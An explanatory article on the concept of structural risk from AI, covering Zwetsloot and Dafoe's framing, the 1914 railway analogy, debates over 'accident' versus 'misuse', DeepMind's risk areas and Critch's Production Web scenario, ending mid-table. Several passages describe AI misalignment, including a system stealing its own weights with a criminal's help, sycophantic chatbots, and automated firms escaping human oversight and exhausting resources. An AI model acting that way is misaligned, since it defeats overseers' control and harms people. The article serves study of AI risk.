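# Structural risk from AI: what the term means and how it is used in writing on existential and catastrophic risk

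## Accident risk, misuse risk and the case for a third perspective

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that comes largely from the incentives and circumstances in which people build and use AI, rather than from one actor's malice or error. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Most analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that some serious dangers fitted neither category. Researchers who worry about very large harms from AI have since adopted the term, though not all of them use it in the same sense.

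Two older terms describe harms by their size. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an example. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers very large harm to humanity, whether or not recovery is possible. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left enough survivors to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

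The terms "accident risk" and "misuse risk" classify risks by their cause. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. It includes what AI researchers call misalignment, where a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, in the clearest cases with malicious intent, as when someone fakes a video of a politician to disrupt an election. Harm from either cause can be small or large, so an accident may cause minor damage to a car or, with a powerful enough system, kill a great many people.

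### Structure and agency

The word "structural" comes from the social sciences. Social scientists can explain an event by agency, meaning what particular people wanted, believed and decided, or by structure, meaning the situation those people were in. That situation includes the rules, the rewards and penalties, what each person could know, and what their rivals could do to them. Most accounts of real events use both, and scholars argue over how much weight to give each.

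The Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game between two players, illustrates the difference. Suppose two states on the brink of war can each hold back or strike, and each outcome has an illustrative score. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both strike, each gets 1. A state that strikes alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each state scores more by striking whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two rational states both strike and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Putting a gentler leader in charge of one state doesn't solve the problem, because the other state still gains by striking. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the origins of the First World War, the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls teaching this game on the first day of his introductory course. Now and then a student would raise a question about structure by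 asking him, "Who put the people in this situation?"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe make much the same distinction. People who think about misuse imagine changing a wrongdoer's motives or keeping the technology from him, while people who think about accidents imagine a more careful or competent engineer. Both groups suppose that changing one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations it would not, and that the surrounding conditions may matter more than the trigger, as the steepness of a slope may matter more than whatever starts an avalanche. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not estimate how many situations fit this assumption.

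### The argument of the 2019 article

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who view AI risk in terms of accidents or misuse tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. This focus affects which remedies they consider. Those worried about misuse had begun to discuss reviewing AI research before publication, to keep dangerous capabilities from unethical actors. Those worried about accidents worked on making systems interpretable, so that humans have some insight into what an algorithm is doing, and robust, so that an error or a new circumstance does not cause a catastrophic failure. Similar remedies include ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culpable individuals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add to this work, not replace it, and argued that the chain of causes is often much longer, with more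 places to intervene.

Calling something an "accident" doesn't prevent anyone from tracing its causes further back. A competent crash investigator will ask who set the deadline as well as which part failed. The complaint is therefore only about which causes people tend to look for. The article has a stronger claim about harms whose immediate cause is neither an accident nor obvious misuse, because the usual categories give an investigator nowhere to start.

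To find such harms, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking five things about a technology:

- Does it make defensive and offensive actions overlap? If so, a state arming for its own protection looks like a state preparing to attack.
- Does it produce dual-use capabilities, good for both peaceful and harmful purposes, that could easily spread?
- Does it leave people less certain of their situation, or likelier to misread it?
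- Does it create new ways for someone to profit at the public's expense, or to make a system perform better by making it less safe?
- Does it make competition appear more winner-take-all? People who expect nothing for second place will accept dangers they would otherwise refuse.

The answer to at least one of these questions would be "yes" for almost any important technology. The questions help identify candidate mechanisms but are not much use for ranking them.

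All five concern a technology's effects on its surroundings, which are half of the scheme. Even when no system fails, AI can change the political, social or economic setting in ways that put even well-intentioned and competent decision-makers under pressure to make harmful or risky choices. By 2019, the example analysts had worked out most clearly was nuclear deterrence, which better surveillance might upset by exposing hidden weapons. Cyber operations are another example. Many people expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, which would give each side more reason to break into the other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. The article also lists economic cases. AI might favour big companies through increasing returns to scale, make it more attractive to replace workers with capital, or reduce privacy by making data cheaper to collect and sell.

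Existing structures can also affect AI, creating pressures that cause harms that look at first like accidents or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake under commercial pressure. Better engineering alone does not remove such pressure. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for every company at once if regulators have the money and competence, but no authority can do the same for competing countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy and to start work early on shared norms and institutions. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival states sometimes establish them.

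### The railway timetables of 1914

The article opens with an example from outside AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that, on a prominent interpretation of the First World War, Europe's railways helped to cause the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The railways had this effect without malfunctioning or being misused.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the boldest version of this argument, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Derrick explains the reasoning in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives. The continental powers had conscript armies of millions, and only trains could get them to the frontier in time. A double-track line that carried 12 trains a day in 1870 could carry 60 by 1914. Mobilising the German army alone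 would take 20,800 trains, according to Ham in *War by train timetable*. Planners assigned every unit an hour, a train and a destination in advance. The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* explains that everyone accepted that the power which finished first could strike first and might win before the other side was ready. A government that had started mobilising could therefore hardly pause, and its neighbours fell behind while they waited. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet on 31 July that each day's delay meant the loss of 15 to 20 kilometres of territory.

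Germany had a particular reason to hurry because its war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, relied on beating France before Russia had fully mobilised. Every Russian preparation left Germany less time to do this. In a letter to the chancellor on 29 July, the chief of the German general staff warned that the military situation was becoming less favourable by the day (Moltke, 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*).

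It is harder to say how rigid the schedules were. When the Kaiser asked in 1914 whether the army could go east instead of west, Moltke told him no. Tsouras relates that Staab, the head of the railway department, learned of this only after the war and was so offended that he published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men east in ten days. But Staab was defending his department's reputation with the benefit of hindsight, and his plan was never tested. Austria-Hungary's experience suggests that the schedules were rigid. Its commanders had heard repeatedly that they could redirect one large force, the B Echelon, without trouble until the fifth day of mobilisation. When they needed to turn against Russia, the first day of actual mobilisation slipped to 4 August, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years.

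Historians object mainly to the timetable argument's account of who chose war, and when. Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, calls the argument "specious". He argues that in each capital about a dozen people at most chose war after weighing it, and that the generals' pleas for mobilisation had no effect until the politicians had decided. The dates support him for Vienna and Berlin. *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, dates Germany's promise of unconditional support for Austria-Hungary to 5 July. Two days later ministers in Vienna agreed, with one dissenter, to provoke a war with Serbia through an ultimatum. They then held the ultimatum back until 23 July, partly because soldiers were on leave for the harvest, so a timetable was not forcing them to act.

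In the last days of the crisis, however, time for negotiating ran out. At three in the morning on 30 July the German chancellor, who had just learned of a partial Russian mobilisation, demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement, but Russia ordered general mobilisation the same day. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, writing in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, thinks it "largely correct" that this mobilisation cut off a political process that would normally have ended in agreement. But he adds that the governments had started to bargain seriously only because military preparations had made the danger real.

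So Taylor's claim is too strong. The schedules probably did not make anybody want a war, but left very little time for second thoughts. Railways also gave German leaders a reason to choose war, which fits Herwig's picture of deliberate choice rather well. They feared that Russia would enlarge its army and improve its railways until Germany could no longer win, so a war in 1914 looked better to them than a war later. Such beliefs could matter without being accurate. Van Evera (1984) argues that railways, like the machine gun and barbed wire, in fact helped defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that the attacker would have the advantage. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, makes the more modest claim that railways quickened international competition even if they did not lead directly to war.

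The railway illustration still serves Zwetsloot and Dafoe's purpose. They acknowledge that historians debate how important the railways were, and they need only a believable way that a technology could raise the risk of disaster while working as intended. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, the popular history that told the story of leaders dragged along by military schedules, was also useful despite doubts about its accuracy. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's reading mistaken but credits it with considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which suggests that a mistaken history can be useful as a warning even though it isn't evidence.

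The outbreak of war in 1914 is poor evidence that structure outweighs agency. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, hold that Germany's leaders wanted the war in a way that the French and Russian leaders did not. If they are right, a different government in Berlin might well have kept the peace that summer. The case would then fail the article's own test, since changing one agent would have made a large difference. Jervis expects that historians will never agree for long. Showing that structural causes matter a great deal, and not merely that they can exist, will require a better case.

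### How the term spread

The doubtful history did not hurt the article's reception. GovAI, Dafoe's centre, lists it among its research papers on the page *Thinking About Risks From AI*. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the safety of advanced AI, included it in its curriculum, where at least some readers first met the term. The article also prompted attempts to clarify the idea. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, draws mostly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, including a talk by Zwetsloot, and repeats their criticism that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a great deal.

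The post also defines misuse more narrowly, as the use of AI for "some malicious purpose". The 2019 article spoke of unethical use and treated malice only as the clearest case. Under the narrower definition, a company that knowingly harms the public for profit, without wishing anyone ill, is no longer an obvious case of misuse and may be classed as a structural risk instead. The 2019 article offers little help in classifying such cases. Zwetsloot and Dafoe almost always wrote of a structural "perspective", and used the phrase "structural risks" only once, in their last paragraph, without defining it.

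## Defining structural risk by intent, competence and incentives

A natural way to define structural risk is by the cause of the harm. In a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one co-author wrote that things can go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. Someone who wanted categories could then call a harm misuse if it is mostly due to malintent, an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, and structural if it is mostly due to incentives. The co-author called this scheme unnecessary and confusing in the same comment. It is still worth examining, because it gives about the simplest definition available and its faults recur in more careful ones.

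### Three causes and three kinds of risk

The definition needs three premises:

1. Malice, incompetence and incentives are the only reasons why people cause harm with AI.
2. In any given case, one of these reasons outweighs the others.
3. A risk takes its name from the reason that outweighs the others.

If the premises hold, a structural risk is one that would largely remain even if everyone involved were competent and meant well. The clarifications include a scenario in which people hand more and more control to AI systems because anyone who refused would fall behind economically or militarily. Nobody in the scenario is malicious or, supposedly, incompetent. Each actor may see the danger clearly and still think that refusing would only give a rival the advantage, though one might question how competent it is to give away control that nobody can take back.

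The first premise is false, because people can also be unlucky. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions an AI system that designs a new compound with destructive properties the system did not predict. If its users took every reasonable precaution, they were not incompetent in any useful sense. The list needs at least one more entry, for ignorance that nobody could have avoided.

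The AI system itself may be another cause of catastrophe, besides malice, incompetence and incentives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives four proximate causes: intentional, structural, accidental and "internal", which covers AI systems that go rogue. A rogue system could still be traced to its developers' malice, incompetence or response to incentives. But according to the same paper, nobody yet knows how to control highly advanced AI. If that counts as incompetence, even the most careful developers are incompetent, and the word no longer distinguishes them from careless ones.

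"Incentives" is also narrower than "structure". A government that attacks because it misreads an ambiguous warning may not have wanted to gain anything by attacking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still look for structural causes, since they asked whether a technology makes people more likely to misread their situation.

The three causes can also overlap. Malice and incompetence are traits of a person, while incentives are part of the person's situation and cause harm only by influencing what people do. Incentives often come earlier in the same causal chain as malice or incompetence. In one example in the clarifications, researchers publish language models to gain a reputation or meet a journal's requirements, and propagandists use the models to produce misinformation. This case is both structural and misuse because the researchers respond to incentives and the propagandists act with malice.

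*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids part of this problem by treating intent and competence as separate dimensions. Competence here describes the model, which may succeed at something people do not want or fail at something they do want. A model that skilfully helps a terrorist is therefore both an intentional risk and a competent one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps three categories, based on whether the main responsibility lies with human users, the AI system or complex interactions, but adds that misuse can enable misalignment and that systemic pressures can amplify individual failures.

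Even intent alone can be hard to establish. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in other documents, classifies each risk by intent. For concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits, 35% of the descriptions presented the risk as intentional, 33% presented it as unintentional, and 31% were classified as "other". These figures reflect how writers describe the risk and are not evidence of how power would become concentrated. Still, if writers split almost evenly on intent, a scheme that first sorts risks by malice will not classify this one reliably.

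The author's own objection was that, in the second premise, "it's pretty unclear what 'mostly' means". For example, suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster when its developers are both careless and in a hurry to beat a rival, and a 1% chance otherwise. Removing just the hurry or just the carelessness would cut the risk by 90%. The two shares add up to 180%, and neither cause accounts for "most" of the risk.

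An exact tie is an extreme case. But even without a tie, which change would help more depends on how large each change is, and there is no common unit for comparing a reduction in competition with an increase in skill. A vague term can still be useful for identifying clear cases. The vagueness is a bigger problem for claims about proportions, such as the claim that most existential risk is structural.

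### A finer scale from criminal law

The terms "malintent" and "incompetence" also leave out much of what lies between them. In the same comment thread, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, posted a five-level scale he had recently learned from law. The table applies it to a hypothetical company that switches off a safety check to release its AI system sooner, after which people die.

| Level | The actor's state of mind | The company |
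|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | Wanted the deaths |
| Oblique intent | Knows that the harm will follow as a side effect | Wanted the early release and knew that people would die |
| Recklessness | Knows that the harm may follow | Knew that people might die |
| Negligence | Does not know, but should | Never considered the danger, though a competent company would have |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Had no way to foresee the danger |

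An actor who causes a known but unwanted side effect therefore has oblique intent if they know that it will happen, and is reckless if they know only that it might. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, explains why the law covers side effects. Direct intention, which means acting to bring about an outcome the actor wants, is the highest level of intent in the common law. But the most serious crimes do not always require it, because society found that it also needed a theory of intention for side effects. For example, a man who bombs an aeroplane for the insurance on its cargo may not want the crew to die, but few people would want that to save him from a murder charge.

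Under the three-cause scheme, the harm in such a case counts as structural. The company knew people would die but bore them no ill will, so malintent does not explain what it did. It understood the consequences, so incompetence does not explain it either, which leaves only incentives. This is an odd result, because it puts the second most serious level on the legal scale in the category that sounds most forgiving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader idea of misuse avoids this result, since it covers unethical use without malice.

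The legal scale can't replace the idea of structural risk, because it grades one actor's attitude to one harm without explaining what produced that attitude. Either competition or arrogance, for example, can make a company reckless. Lawyers also disagree about the ranking. The Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute in the United States, uses a similar order of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, Antill (2025) questions the assumption that intentional harm should bring greater liability than conduct that foreseeably risks the same harm. His main example is homicide, where a killer may act on purpose but reluctantly. If Antill is right, a developer's place on the scale is a poor guide to how much blame the developer deserves.

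### The dispute over the word "accident"

Krueger (2023) explains his complaint at more length in a January forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, without accounting for the harm to other people. He regards this as the default for any unregulated technology that can do such harm on a large scale. He argues that calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves the people responsible, some of whom almost certainly knew better. He also objects to "misuse", because it implies that someone intended the disaster, and he thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are only "somewhat selfish" and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. He asks others to stop drawing the distinction without caveats.

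Many of the replies to Krueger were about what "accident" means. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes "accidents" and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was more forgiving, since it suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. John Wentworth associated "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he took to be the usual sense in engineering. Steven Byrnes cited the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on it had "accident" in its name, and its report assigned lots of blame.

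Rob Bensinger disliked the word "accident" for a different reason: it sounds minor. Breaking a plate is an accident, he wrote, and accidentally destroying a universe is "something a bit worse than that". He also rejected "recklessness", which another commenter had suggested, because researchers who do not feel reckless will assume the warning is meant for someone else. A similar problem arises in law. English courts ask whether the defendant personally foresaw the risk, so a developer who has convinced himself there is no danger may count only as negligent.

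Different fields use the word "accident" differently. Commenters noted that people in aviation call crashes accidents even though everyone knows they sometimes happen, while people in road safety are abandoning the word because it seems to excuse the driver. Krueger granted that "accident" could simply mean a result that nobody deliberately selected, but thought that people rarely use it that way. Byrnes eventually allowed that the connotation might vary by region or field. Krueger's critics seem to be right, at least about technology, since it is easy to find well-known accidents for which people were blamed. But agreeing on what the word means would not explain why an AI disaster is likely or how to prevent one.

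### The dispute over causes

Byrnes proposed a test to separate the two disputes. In any text that Krueger objected to, "accident" would be replaced with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI code did not specifically intend and desire. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.) If Krueger no longer objected, the dispute was about a word. Krueger said he would still object. His objection was partly to the word, because he thought people who say "accident" often reason as if nobody could have foreseen the result. It was also about causes, because the new phrase implies that there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which already rules out many of the ways a disaster might happen.

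Byrnes and Bensinger both wanted to keep a distinction between AI that does what its developers intended and AI that does not. Byrnes wanted it because newcomers tend to assume that anyone who talks about human extinction from AI must mean that a villain wants it, even after he has corrected them many times. Bensinger also used the distinction to sort mixed cases. He classed a would-be dictator's failure to control his own AI as an accident, because the dictator's aims make no difference if he cannot achieve them. That rule is sensible for designing technical safeguards, but it is less useful for finding out why people build AI that they cannot control, since it groups the dictator with a conscientious laboratory that overlooked one bug.

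Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome, or that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. The second sense is oblique intent, and a choice between "intended" and "not intended" does not distinguish it from the first. Krueger's view was that "A known side-effect is not an accident." Seb Farquhar suggested that Krueger and Wentworth disagreed less than they seemed to. On Farquhar's reading, the harms Krueger had in mind were negligent but not intended, and would fall between accident and misuse as both men used the words. Byrnes and Bensinger counted any bad result that the developers did not intend as an accident, so under their definition these harms would be accidents.

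Byrnes agreed with Krueger that "accident vs misuse" is a poor dichotomy for existential risk from AGI, and he offered a good counterexample. In it, two countries fight a war, each side's AGI helps its generals as they wish, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Neither system does anything its designers did not want, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. Krueger had added a note to his post explaining that he objected mainly to the pairing, not to the two words.

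They still disagreed about where to direct attention. Krueger worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less cautious. Byrnes was looking for a technical plan that a single team could follow to build one AGI without a catastrophe that nobody wanted. He treated coordination problems separately in his chart of the subject, which Krueger thought was a mistake. Krueger also thought the world could more easily agree never to build AGI than agree to build it only once it is safe, while Byrnes doubted that anyone could put it off forever. Neither offered evidence on how much of the danger comes from incentives and how much from technical difficulty.

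Krueger holds both that developers "should have known better" and that the problem is mainly structural. These claims are compatible because competition may explain why recklessness is common without excusing anyone who is reckless.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe and Sebastian Farquhar, took a more practical approach in 2025. They wanted to group the routes to severe harm by the remedies that would work against them, so they asked, among other things, which actor, if any, has bad intent.

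| Risk area | What happens | Key driver | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Security, restricted access, monitoring of users |
| Misalignment | The AI system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | Better oversight and training, with access controls and monitoring in case these fail |
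| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | Testing, gradual deployment, checks on each action before the system carries it out |
| Structural risks | Many agents interact harmfully and no single agent is at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | Often new norms or institutions |

The DeepMind paper distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows, much as the legal scale separates oblique intent from accident. The paper uses "know" very broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if the reason lies in the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it. A chatbot that flatters users because its training rewarded flattery is therefore misaligned, while one that jokes about death with a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral has made a mistake. *Taking a responsible path to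 AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, lists "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes".

The paper describes the areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", so nobody has to decide which area a risk mostly belongs to. If a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can apply the main remedies for both misuse and misalignment. The areas also leave gaps. Misuse has to go against the developer's intent, so a developer who builds AI in order to seize power falls outside that definition and the other three.

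Section 4 of the paper defines structural risks by two conditions. The risks "cover harms that no human or AI intends", and their cause works so slowly that people should, in principle, have "plenty of time to counteract it". The first condition excludes misuse and misalignment, and the second excludes mistakes, which come from a short run of outputs while the surroundings stay roughly constant. Shah and colleagues attribute structural risks to the way society is structured, to complex interactions and to individual human proclivities. Their overview treats incentives as a key driver, but the definition does not require them and mostly covers harms that fall outside the other three areas.

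The paper also has two other wordings, which do not always agree with section 4. In the overview, a risk is structural when no single agent is at fault. In the extended abstract, it is structural when changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. One of the paper's examples is AI companions that distract people from genuine relationships. Suppose a single company dominates this market and knows what its product does to its users. Section 4 would count the risk as structural because the company does not want the harm, which builds up over years. But the company is at fault, and a change in its behaviour might prevent most of the harm, so the risk fits neither of the other wordings.

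A sudden market crash might give the opposite result. Trading systems at several firms trigger one another's selling, and the market collapses in minutes. Perhaps no firm is at fault and none could have prevented the crash alone, but nobody had time to counteract it. The crash would meet the condition about time if its real cause were the gradual spread of such systems, which left plenty of time to act. But almost any sudden disaster has a slow cause in this sense, so the condition would then exclude very little.

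Shah and colleagues at DeepMind left both mistakes and structural risks out of their paper's scope. They think ordinary safety engineering already works well against mistakes and that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely. They see structural risks as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach. An AI developer can do less about structural risks, because they often require new norms or institutions, and deciding what would count as a solution may take a wider political discussion. These reasons don't imply that structural risks are unlikely. Shah and colleagues also think better alignment techniques would help governments by letting them hold models to loosely specified rules, and they want shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

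The paper groups risks by similar remedies, a principle that structural risks fit badly if each needs its own remedy. The remedies for the other areas may also depend on structural ones. For example, military use is one of two settings where the paper finds severe harm from mistakes most plausible, because competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. Testing is the remedy for mistakes, but the same pressure may be why nobody tests enough.

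### Shared blame and no blame

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum calling for more work on structural risks uses a phrase similar to "no single agent is at fault". It defines a structural risk as one where many events add up to a bad outcome and "no individual actor or action can be specifically blamed". Its example is crude oil, which has led to rising seas, microplastics, polluted cities and belligerent oil-rich states. The definition fits rising seas well, since billions of people have burned oil, but it fits belligerent states less well because particular leaders decide to threaten or invade their neighbours.

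The wording could mean at least three things: that nobody did anything wrong, that many people each did something wrong, or that one person did and nobody can find out who. Suppose ten companies each release an AI system without proper testing, and each knows that its release adds an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 9.6%. If one of them behaves well, the risk falls only to about 8.6%. Nobody can single out one company as the culprit, but all ten are reckless on the legal scale.

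Shared blame therefore calls for different remedies than no blame. A government could fine all ten companies, or make each liable for the danger it adds. If none had done anything wrong, punishing them would be unfair, and the government would have to change the rules under which they compete.

Definitions based on fault also make the classification depend on a moral judgement. Two people might agree on everything that happened and what caused it, including what each company knew and what its rivals were doing, and still disagree about whether a company was at fault if waiting would have bankrupted it. They would then disagree about whether the risk was structural. The wording in the extended abstract of Shah and colleagues avoids this problem because the classification depends only on whether changing one person or one system would have prevented the harm. In the case of the ten companies,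 it probably would not have, whoever is to blame.

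## Defining structural risk by how causes converge on the same harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained the structural perspective by comparing it to an avalanche that many different people could set off. If a slope is steep and busy enough, keeping one skier off it makes little difference, because another will probably start the slide. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that preventing the avalanche would mean stopping everyone who might trigger it, which is probably very hard.

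The comparison suggests a definition that ignores motive and fault. Under this single-actor counterfactual test, a risk is structural if it would stay much the same whichever single actor behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed only that in many situations the risk "would basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". Shah and colleagues went further in their extended abstract and roughly turned this assumption into a definition.

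To state the test more exactly, let R be the probability of the harm as things stand, and let Rᵢ be the probability if actor i alone behaved as safely as it could. That change would reduce the risk by a proportion (R − Rᵢ)/R. The risk is structural if this proportion is small for every actor, and not structural if any one actor could remove most of the risk alone.

The counterfactual test measures how many people could set off the avalanche and how likely each of them is to do it, not how steep the slope is. If only one skier ever used a steep slope, and nothing else could start an avalanche, keeping him away would prevent it, even though the steepness would still explain why he was dangerous.

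### Ten developers and one developer

Suppose ten AI developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the total risk is about 89%. If one developer shuts down, the risk is still 87%. If a new rule halves every developer's chance to 10%, the total falls to 65%. If there were only one developer, shutting it down would cut the risk from 20% to zero.

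| Developers, each with a 20% chance | Total risk | Risk after one shuts down | Proportion of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 12% |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | 3% |

Only the number of developers changes across the table. Each developer is equally dangerous, and they could all have the same motives and face the same pressures. Structural risk in this sense is therefore a matter of degree, and any line between structural and non-structural risks would be arbitrary. A risk can become more structural just because another company enters the market.

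A change that "barely helps" in relative terms can still help a lot in absolute terms. Shutting down one of the ten removes only 3% of the risk, but that is 2.7 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, that reduction would save more than 200 million lives in expectation. A developer could not reasonably use the small proportion as an excuse to carry on.

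Acting on every developer at once does not solve the problem either. Halving each developer's chance would reduce the total risk about as much as closing five of the ten, which would leave it at 67%. Bringing the total down to 20% would require closing nine developers or cutting the chance for all ten from 20% to about 2% each. Broad measures therefore look better than measures aimed at one company, but this calculation leaves out what each would cost and whether anyone could enforce it.

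The example also assumes that the other nine carry on as before. They might take over the departed company's customers and hurry to serve them. If that raised each one's chance from 20% to just 22%, the total would be back at 89%, and the departure would not have reduced the risk. If the other nine instead responded by halving their chances, the risk would fall to 61%. The counterfactual has no definite answer without an assumption about how the others respond. Researchers use models of technology races to try to work out which response to expect.

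Whether a risk counts as structural can also depend on whether the question is asked before or after the catastrophe. Beforehand, nobody knows which of the ten developers will cause it, so changing any one of them helps little. Afterwards, it may be obvious. In about 30% of the cases where the catastrophe happens, exactly one developer causes it, and changing that developer alone would have prevented it. This share is higher when each developer's chance of causing the catastrophe is small. With ten companies that each add a 1% chance, exactly one would be responsible in about 96% of catastrophes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk, which is a question to ask beforehand. The wording of Shah and colleagues, about what "would not have been prevented", sounds more like a question to ask afterwards. The forward-looking version is better for a definition of risk, since otherwise a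 danger could stop being structural once the catastrophe happened.

It is also unclear who counts as an actor. A legislature is in one sense a single actor, and it might make all ten developers safer by changing the law. If legislatures count, few domestic risks would pass the test, and the ones that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted governments to address through regulation would fail it. The definition works only if it counts the actors who might cause the harm and excludes those who set the rules for them.

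### Processes that do not depend on who acts

The ten developers are independent, so when one of them leaves, the risk falls and nothing raises it again. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on existential risk from AI, was interested in cases where something does raise it again. His March 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes involving many agents that tend to play out no matter which agents carry out which steps. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors instead of one.

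Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route for everyone, but who is at the front can change along the way. He observes that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, he thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might be both harder and less effective than changing the structure of society.

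Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop behind it, a mechanism that corrects departures from the usual course, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. In a competitive market, a company that produces more slowly than its rivals loses business to them and must then speed up or shrink. Either way, production as a whole keeps getting faster. Someone who has identified the loop can predict the general direction of events without knowing which company will do what.

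The *Clarifications* post describes the avalanche as essentially the same idea as Critch's. The two overlap, but Critch's concept is more demanding because it involves a process that tends to replace actors who withdraw. Other companies tend to fill the gap that a cautious company leaves in a market, while a skier who stays off a slope isn't replaced in this way. Critch called structural risk "a fairly agent-agnostic perspective" and said that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to the control loops that make such processes last.

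He did not think all these processes were bad. He endorsed Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition among regulators, which he saw as an attempt to start a protective process. He also advised against treating the processes as agents, because he thought this would confuse more than it helped.

### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a story about human extinction called the Production Web. In the first version, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into software that helps managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind, so the others automate further. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading mainly with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until they no longer need anything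 from outside the group.

Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with software and robots, and given the workers generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law mainly protects consumer welfare. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

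Critch then retells the story with different agents doing different things.

| Version | What companies automate first | What happens to banking | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies switch to purely digital currencies because banks are too slow | Regulators lose the paper trail and cannot follow what the companies are doing |
| 1b | Software engineering, then management | As in 1a | As in 1a |
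| 1c | Management | Some banks automate and keep up with the companies | Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind |

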